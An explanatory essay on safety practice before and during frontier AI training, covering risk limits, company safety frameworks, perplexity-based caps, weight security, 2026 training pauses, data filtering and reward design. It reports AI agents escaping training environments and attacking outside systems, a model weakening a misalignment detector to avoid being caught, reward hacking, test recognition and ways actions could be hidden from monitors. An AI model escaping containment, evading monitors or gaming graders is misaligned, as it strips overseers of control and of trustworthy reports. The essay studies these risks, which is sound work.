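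The physicist Max Tegmark suggested in 2025 that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence. He put it at about 90 percent. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Some of the project's physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Later accounts often misstate this as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, disputed the story and said the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible.

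If Bethe was right, the bomb project's scientists used well-understood physics to rule out a disaster, which makes the project a poor precedent for accepting a small risk of extinction. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a training run will produce, so an AI company that calculated a Compton constant would rely much more on judgement.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants governments to set a limit on the risk and make developers prove that they are below it before they may proceed. Licensing places the same burden of proof on companies in other industries. But his proposal would also make permission depend on calculated probabilities, a use that American nuclear regulators decided in 1990 such probabilities were not suited to.

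### A worked example

Suppose that a government accepts a risk of one in a million per year that developing frontier AI causes a global catastrophe. Suppose also that companies carry out 20 frontier training runs a year and that all the risk comes from these runs. If each run gets an equal share of the risk, as each failure condition does in aviation, the limit per run is one in 20 million. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

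If the best estimate of a run's risk were 1 percent, that would be 200,000 times the limit for each run. Twenty such runs a year would carry a combined risk of about 18 percent, if their risks were independent. Even if the annual target were relaxed a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, each run would still be 2,000 times over its limit, so the exact target hardly affects the conclusion when the estimate is this high.

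The limit for training depends on which other risks the calculation includes. If half the risk came from companies' internal use of finished models, the limit for training would have to be twice as strict. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar choice by American rocket regulators, who at first had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A shared limit like this would let AI companies do a few riskier training runs if the others were safer, but someone would have to track the total risk.

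### What experts estimate

Most expert estimates of catastrophe cover everything that might go wrong with AI over decades, and none refers to a single training run. The estimates also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent and Bengio's 20 percent are near the middle of the public range. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. At the extremes, Tegmark's figure is about 90 percent, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the risk of extinction below 0.01 percent.

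Comparing these figures with the illustrative target requires assuming a period over which the risk is spread. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year, roughly 5,000 times the target of one in a million. Even a total risk of 0.01 percent over the same period would be about five times the target. A developer could therefore estimate a far lower risk than most of the field does and still be unable to claim that it meets the target.

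Opinions about the future of AI are too imprecise for this comparison. People can distinguish a serious possibility from a remote one, but nobody can tell by reflection whether a remote one has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The estimates are good evidence that many well-informed people think the risk is far above what other industries tolerate. They cannot show that a company has reduced the risk to 5 in 100 million, and testing alone could show this only with tens of millions of failure-free trials.

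### Numbers now or commitments that can change

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies should publish numbers anyway. They wrote the paper for MIRI, but the views are their own. They examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions up to March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions or made any provision for estimating probabilities.

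Their deeper objection is that the frameworks focus on dangers the companies have already thought of. Mature industries assume they have missed something and allow for it. Oil companies, for instance, investigate accidents and near misses partly to find risks that nobody had formally recorded. By contrast, Anthropic left the danger of highly persuasive models out of its framework's commitments because it did not understand that danger well enough. The same framework called for a "compelling case" that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a company cannot assume a danger is small if it does not understand it.

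They also criticise how the frameworks use tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that does not show the ability may still have it, because the testers did not ask in the right way or because the model hid it. They would like companies to publish their estimate of the total risk, how often their tests might miss a danger, how reliable their precautions are and how much remaining risk they accept, with the reasoning behind each figure. They want this largely so that outsiders can dispute the numbers.

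Their standard is stricter than some of the practice they appeal to. Reactors operated in the United States for years before anyone could calculate the risk of a whole plant, and the Commission did not settle its safety goals until 1986. The missing numbers still mattered, and regulators relied on containment buildings, remote sites and cautious assumptions to make up for what they could not calculate. The criticism is therefore strongest where a framework has neither a number nor any margin for what its authors may have overlooked.

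Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already answered this type of criticism. He agrees that the frameworks are vague and poorly justified by the standards of nuclear power, but thinks those standards are the wrong ones for now. A nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of events that could damage the core, whereas AI might cause harm in many more ways. The most worrying AI systems also do not exist yet, so nobody can study them. Rigorous answers could take decades, or be possible only once the dangerous systems exist.

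Karnofsky proposes that companies develop their precautions the way they develop products, by publishing an early version, finding its flaws and improving it. He opposes waiting for mature risk management before either building or regulating AI. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open.

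The nuclear history supports him to some extent. The advisory committee expected its 1980 goals to be only a first step, and the Commission tried out its own goals for two years and changed them considerably. But the Commission was revising goals for an industry it regulated, whereas AI companies revise rules for themselves. Companies have since replaced several of the versions that Collman and colleagues studied, and not all of the changes have made the rules stricter. Anthropic's first framework included a promise to plan its finances so it could afford a pause in training, but that promise was gone by March 2025, and the third version later weakened the company's commitments further. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a section on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

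How often companies revise their commitments is therefore a poor measure of progress unless someone also records whether the revisions make them stricter or weaker. Early commitments are still the fastest way to get any precautions, and Karnofsky is probably right that demanding nuclear-style assessments first would delay them. His approach suits failures that companies can learn from, but not irreversible ones. This is why Collman and colleagues want companies to be able to stop while their understanding is poor.

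### Targets without failure statistics

Core melts are also rare, so reactor analysts cannot simply count them. But they can count pump failures and power cuts, and they know from the design how these might combine. Even so, the Commission's advisers warned in 1987 of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". They still thought the goals would help staff make more balanced decisions.

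AI developers have much less evidence from which to calculate risk. A model has no parts with known failure rates, and each generation differs from the last. Copies of one model share its faults, so using several as safeguards adds much less protection than a second hydraulic system adds to an aircraft. A calculated risk of 5 in 100 million per run would today be the product of several guesses, and a company should not receive permission to train a model on the basis of that figure.

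A target can still help show that a risk is too high, which requires far less precision than showing that it is low enough. If a company's own staff put the chance of catastrophe from a run at 1 percent, the true chance could be a thousand times lower and still be 200 times the illustrative limit. A low estimate deserves less trust, because an overlooked danger would make it too low and the company benefits from believing it.

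Regulators could also set limits for intermediate events that happen often enough to count. Core damage is one such event, serious but usually short of a public disaster. The nearest equivalent in AI may be an agent escaping its training environment, or a monitor missing a forbidden action that testers staged. Companies could report how often each happens per thousand runs, and a regulator could require the rate to fall. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve later estimates. Regulators would learn little from these rates about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, but developers would have something to measure before the next training run.

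## What should be in place before a training run starts

Before pretraining starts, a developer has no new weights to protect and can still change its plans. A careful developer would use this time to forecast the model's capabilities and compare them with the capability thresholds in its safety framework. It would start the run only after checking that the precautions for every threshold the model might cross already exist and work. If any were missing, it would shrink the model or delay the run.

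The law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would make part of this procedure compulsory. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training, and regulators could block runs they considered too dangerous, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. METR found in December 2025 that the companies' own frameworks typically provide for tests later, during training and before and after release, when the model already has the abilities in question.

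### Forecasting from smaller models

Engineers can forecast quite well how badly a large model will predict text on average. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a model reads a two-token passage and gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. The product is 1/16, the same as if it had given both tokens 1/4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so its perplexity is 4. Developers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, which they call the log-perplexity or the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

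To forecast the loss of a large run, developers first train several small models by the same method, each with more computing power than the last. Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have losses of 1.60, 1.40 and 1.24. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, a fifth less. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by a fifth less than the one before, the loss will be about 1.11 at 1,000 units and 1.01 at 10,000. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss in this way, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems.

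OpenAI's forecasters were less successful at predicting some other abilities. One test asked whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

A developer cannot tell from a forecast of a model's loss which abilities the model will have. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for log-perplexity, a measure of loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given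 to the correct token rose only from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

Forecasts can also miss gains made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training, above all from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. A forecast based on pretraining loss would therefore have predicted that GPT-5.2 would be about as capable as GPT-4.

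Finally, developers can use small models to forecast how large ones will turn out only while the training method stays the same. OpenAI's losses fell steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to years of research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. If he is right, a developer could make a forecast from its small models and then change the method before the large run begins.

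A developer can therefore use a forecast to decide what to prepare for, but not to show that a model will stay below a threshold. If the plausible range of abilities extends past a threshold, the safe course is to have that threshold's precautions ready and to pause the run at set points to test the model.

### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracks dangerous AI abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at the Critical threshold could open new ones. In biology, for example, a High model gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once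 connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole process of making one without human intervention.

It makes sense that OpenAI extends its safeguards to development only at the Critical level. A model that helps novices is dangerous mainly when many people can use it, so the company can prevent most of the harm by not releasing the model and by guarding the weights. Withholding a Critical model is not enough, because a single employee or thief could use it to do severe damage, and a model that can improve itself would do so inside the company even if no customer ever used it.

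A model reaches the Critical level during the development that the safeguards are supposed to cover, so a company that starts building them only when its tests show a Critical ability has already been working without them. It can avoid this only by building them earlier, based on a forecast, or by stopping the run when test results approach the threshold.

OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The company has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall situation had changed, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly.

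The version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined in December 2025 paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. A model reached the lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use such weapons. It reached the higher threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, but these definitions show how a company can base a threshold on whom a model would help.

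Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and set each threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. In 2025 these levels covered more risks than its competitors' thresholds did, including harmful manipulation and misalignment as well as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework. It was still studying whether models might deliberately underperform in tests or undermine safeguards, and had not yet set thresholds for either.

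Companies also have to choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines are stricter than comparing each model only with its predecessor, which could let ten small improvements add up to a dangerous ability without any one of them crossing the threshold.

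### How the frameworks score

A framework can contain sensible thresholds and still leave it unclear what the company will do when a model reaches one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies to see how much they promise. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

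A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had promised on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

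Several of the gaps affect the decision to start a run. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers nobody has identified yet, although forecasts tend to miss surprising abilities. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The criteria called for precautions against loss of control, but companies typically described open research questions instead.

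They also left themselves a lot of room to decide later. Many wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development, often without saying who would make the final decision. Some promised to develop a precaution in future but didn't specify what it would be, so nobody outside the company could check before a run whether it was in place. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a risk executive, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits.

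These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may take more or less care than it promises. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The standard they applied comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights.

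The low scores are partly to be expected if Karnofsky is right that companies should publish early and improve later. Stelling and colleagues concede that such scores may be natural in a young field. But scores below 54 percent are hard to excuse on those grounds, because companies could reach that level by copying promises their rivals have already made. This is most obvious in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries and need no new science to appoint a risk officer. The youth of the field is a better excuse in risk analysis, where even the combined best practice reaches only 39 percent.

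Vague promises also make the law harder to enforce. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, it would be difficult to show that it broke that promise.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores because he wanted developers to agree on a shared limit. They would commit not to build models beyond a certain point, measured by perplexity and other tests, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that the industry could cap the yearly growth of capabilities and let an international body inspect the largest projects.

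On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient before going past each limit.

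They want the requirements for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. More capable models have proved harder to monitor. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Perplexity is useful for decisions that companies must make before training because they can forecast it from small models, whereas they can test for an ability such as hacking only once a model exists. They can also track perplexity throughout the run, and it stays useful for longer than most tests. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity can keep falling as models improve.

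Pachocki named four weaknesses himself:

- Developers use different data for training and for testing, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures show how well its models predict the company's own internal code.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It matters only because new abilities have tended to appear as it fell.
- It does not register progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable and leaves the score unchanged.
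- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is impossible to predict with certainty, and as models approach the floor, smaller and smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

Companies can overcome the first weakness by using the same test. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. For companies that divide text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring error per byte of text.

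The third weakness is more serious for a limit because a company whose model had reached the agreed perplexity could keep improving it through reinforcement learning without changing its score. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have gone almost unnoticed under such a rule. To address this, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but it has not specified which ones or how much they would count.

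It is hard to decide where the limit should be because the floor is unknown. In the invented series above, the losses approach 0.60 and never go below it, but someone who saw only the first two models could not know that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model would typically assign the correct token a probability of about 50%. He does not know what those abilities will be. He expects that by then models will be better at recognising tests and the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well.

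Others doubt that perplexity scores mean as much as Pachocki believes. Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz accepts that models got better at mathematics as their perplexity fell, but says almost everything about them was improving at the time, so one change need not have caused the other. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little data.

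Even so, he welcomes the measure and wants other companies to publish their scores. He quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because developers are getting more out of each unit of computing power. These efficiency gains are also a problem for the treaty that MIRI's researchers propose, which would cap the number of computing operations in a run.

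Another gap in OpenAI's proposal is that Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts a body of text. No perplexity score corresponds to the ability of one person, or of all people together, so the other evaluations would have to supply that comparison.

OpenAI has not yet named a first limit or a date. It has also not said how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. A developer planning a run in early 2027 could track the proposed number but could not tell from the proposal when to stop.

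### Protecting the weights from the first saved copy

During pretraining, software regularly saves a copy of the weights so that a hardware failure does not waste weeks of work. Each copy is a usable model, and the later ones are nearly as good as the final one, so security has to be in place before the first save.

How much security is enough depends on who might try to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND described five levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

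1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them.
3. Organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the leading state cyber units.
5. The highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Some developers have stated their security goals. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended the second security level for models that cross its thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, the third for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and the fourth for models that automate it. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the defences would hold.

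In November 2026, Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments so that its methods are also harder to steal. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps write.

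The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain. Many may have been trivial. Amodei said companies across the industry were finding similar numbers now that they use AI to search for vulnerabilities. So Anthropic is probably not unusually careless, but attackers can search with AI too, and companies that have not yet made such an effort may have thousands of open flaws.

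An example from OpenAI shows why Anthropic wants to depend less on outside software. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February without realising it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. A company that writes its own tools can correct them at once, but it loses the many outside users who might have noticed a mistake, and it has to trust code that its own AI model helped to write.

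### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers stopped or postponed training several times in 2026. OpenAI was first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. To secure its training environments, it announced a two-week pause on 18 August in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic's models had also broken into outside computers. On 31 August, the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. This was narrower than halting a model's development, because other training could continue.

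OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

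OpenAI ended this second pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

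Outsiders have only partly checked these repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but they had not verified this.

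In late November, Anthropic announced the longest postponement, moving the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the main purpose is to protect the weights better from theft and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to such work and is now moving more than 100 others. It is also assessing how major new training methods affect safety and monitorability before it uses them.

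Of these decisions, only Anthropic's delay came before the model existed. The earlier pauses interrupted training after something had gone wrong, and they could not have prevented the theft of weights already on the companies' servers. Anthropic chose to delay even though the prospectus for its share sale that same month had said that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz reports.

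The competitive harm is harder to establish. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI likewise said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of its announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, but a single day's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence.

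A delay may also slow progress by less than its full length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so the company may start in January with better methods than it had in November. Shortly before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If better methods make up for some of the lost time, the main benefit of the delay will be the security and alignment work done during it.

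Anthropic decides whether that work has been sufficient. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. The law he proposes would also allow a regulator to stop the run from starting.

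## Choosing the data, tasks and rewards used in training

Better security can stop people from stealing a model's weights, but it does not change what the model knows or how it behaves. Developers influence both through the text they choose for pretraining and, later, the tasks and rewards they use in reinforcement learning. A thief cannot easily extract knowledge that the weights never contained, and an agent that has not learned to cheat is less likely to try to escape its training environment.

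### Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

A model that refuses to answer a question about biological weapons may still contain the information needed to answer it. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the refusals with further training, often within a few hundred small adjustments to the weights. Developers can try to prevent this by deleting the relevant documents before pretraining, so that the model never learns the answer.

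O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed at this stage.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The software deletes those above a chosen threshold.

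The first stage of filtering is crude but uses very little computing power, and it means the second stage doesn't have to process most of the data. The second stage can keep a harmless school text that the first stage flagged for mentioning pathogens. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. They preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so for most of the pretraining data they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8.4 percent of the total.

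The filtered models were tested on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so questions that other models could answer from the options alone were removed. In a harder version, models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

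The filtered models also withstood retraining unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. Models with safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

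However, the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. A state that had stolen a frontier model could run a far longer attack on more chips, and could supply its own biology papers. Larger models may also be able to infer some of the missing facts from the general science left in their training data. The filter makes stolen weights harder to misuse, but nobody has shown that it would stop a determined and well-funded group.

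Filtering's other weakness is that a model does not need to remember what it can look up. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool could find such a passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model might add little, but a novice may need help to understand the results. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

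A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model's lead over chance shrank from 8.7 to 5.8 points, the 33 percent reduction Anthropic reported. Scores on tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the weapons questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect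 a frontier model.

It also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. In an artificial test, a large model following written instructions identified harmful documents better than the other classifiers. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. A developer may therefore have to pretrain a model to find out whether its filter works. A filter that is too strict mainly weakens the model's ability in ordinary chemistry and biology.

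Outsiders know little about how frontier developers use such filters. OpenAI has said that it filtered the pretraining data of a model whose weights it published, especially to remove hazardous biological knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies can afford this work but disclose very little about it. *Deep Ignorance* found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what it had removed or how it had measured success.

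Filtering suits knowledge that few legitimate users need. It is a poor defence against cyberattacks, because a model that finds and repairs flaws in software needs much the same knowledge as one that exploits them. Anthropic's team also suggested removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or cheat in training, but did not test whether this would improve a model's behaviour.

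### How rewarding a shortcut can change a model

In reinforcement learning, the choice of what to reward poses more danger than the text the model is given. A flawed programming task might teach the model a trick that works only on that task, or it might make the model more likely to cheat in general.

Experiments by the researcher Owain Evans and others in 2025 suggested that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, they trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. It then recommended that a bored user try random expired medicines, suggested making money through theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Harmless training data could also have odd effects. A model trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds began to express nineteenth-century views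 about women.

Anthropic found a similar problem with reward hacking in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model that had learned to cheat produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. After Anthropic tried to correct the model with further training based on people's preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer that tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

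Because it is hard to block every possible reward hack, Anthropic tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the model's instructions during training allow reward hacking. Taking a shortcut then breaks no rule, so training should be less likely to teach the model that breaking rules is rewarded. Strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect, making sabotage and lying more likely.

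In separate work, Anthropic found it difficult to predict which inoculation instructions would work best, and in some cases the benefit shrank with longer training. A developer that relied on inoculation alone would still be training its model on tasks that reward cheating.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's researchers investigated how much harm such tasks do. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated often, including in a simulation of the conditions that preceded the attack. But it behaved no worse than the normal model on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted suggestions that it escape to the internet.

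This is more encouraging than the experiments on insecure code, except that Astral Codex Ten reports that Hacker Opus would do these things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Its bad behaviour was limited to graded tasks, but almost any task can be graded. Reinforcement learning consists almost entirely of graded tasks, so a model like this would be most dangerous while its developer was still training it.

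### Repairing the tasks and the scores

OpenAI published its own guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company said its first line of defence is training models to behave as intended, ahead of containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, both AI agents and people should review training tasks and remove faulty ones. Graders, the programs or models that assign scores, should penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop.

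Another rule is that automated graders should not see the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Otherwise, training could reward a model for hiding its intentions, and monitors that read the reasoning would lose their best evidence.

OpenAI has accidentally broken this rule. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some graders saw the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, during the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Outside review is useful here because it would be hard to distinguish a model that had learned to hide its intentions from one that had none to hide.

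A developer could use both OpenAI's penalties and Anthropic's practice of giving permission to cheat (inoculation), though the two may seem contradictory. Penalties reduce the reward for exploits that graders notice, and inoculation is meant to limit the damage from those they miss. With penalties alone, a model could learn to avoid only the exploits that get caught. Reviewing the tasks beforehand is safer because it removes opportunities to cheat, though reviewers will not find every flaw.

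Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The low rates show that a capable model need not cheat often, but they don't show which precautions prevented it. Even at 0.8 percent, a model that attempted a million tasks with flaws like those in the test scenarios would cheat about 8,000 times.

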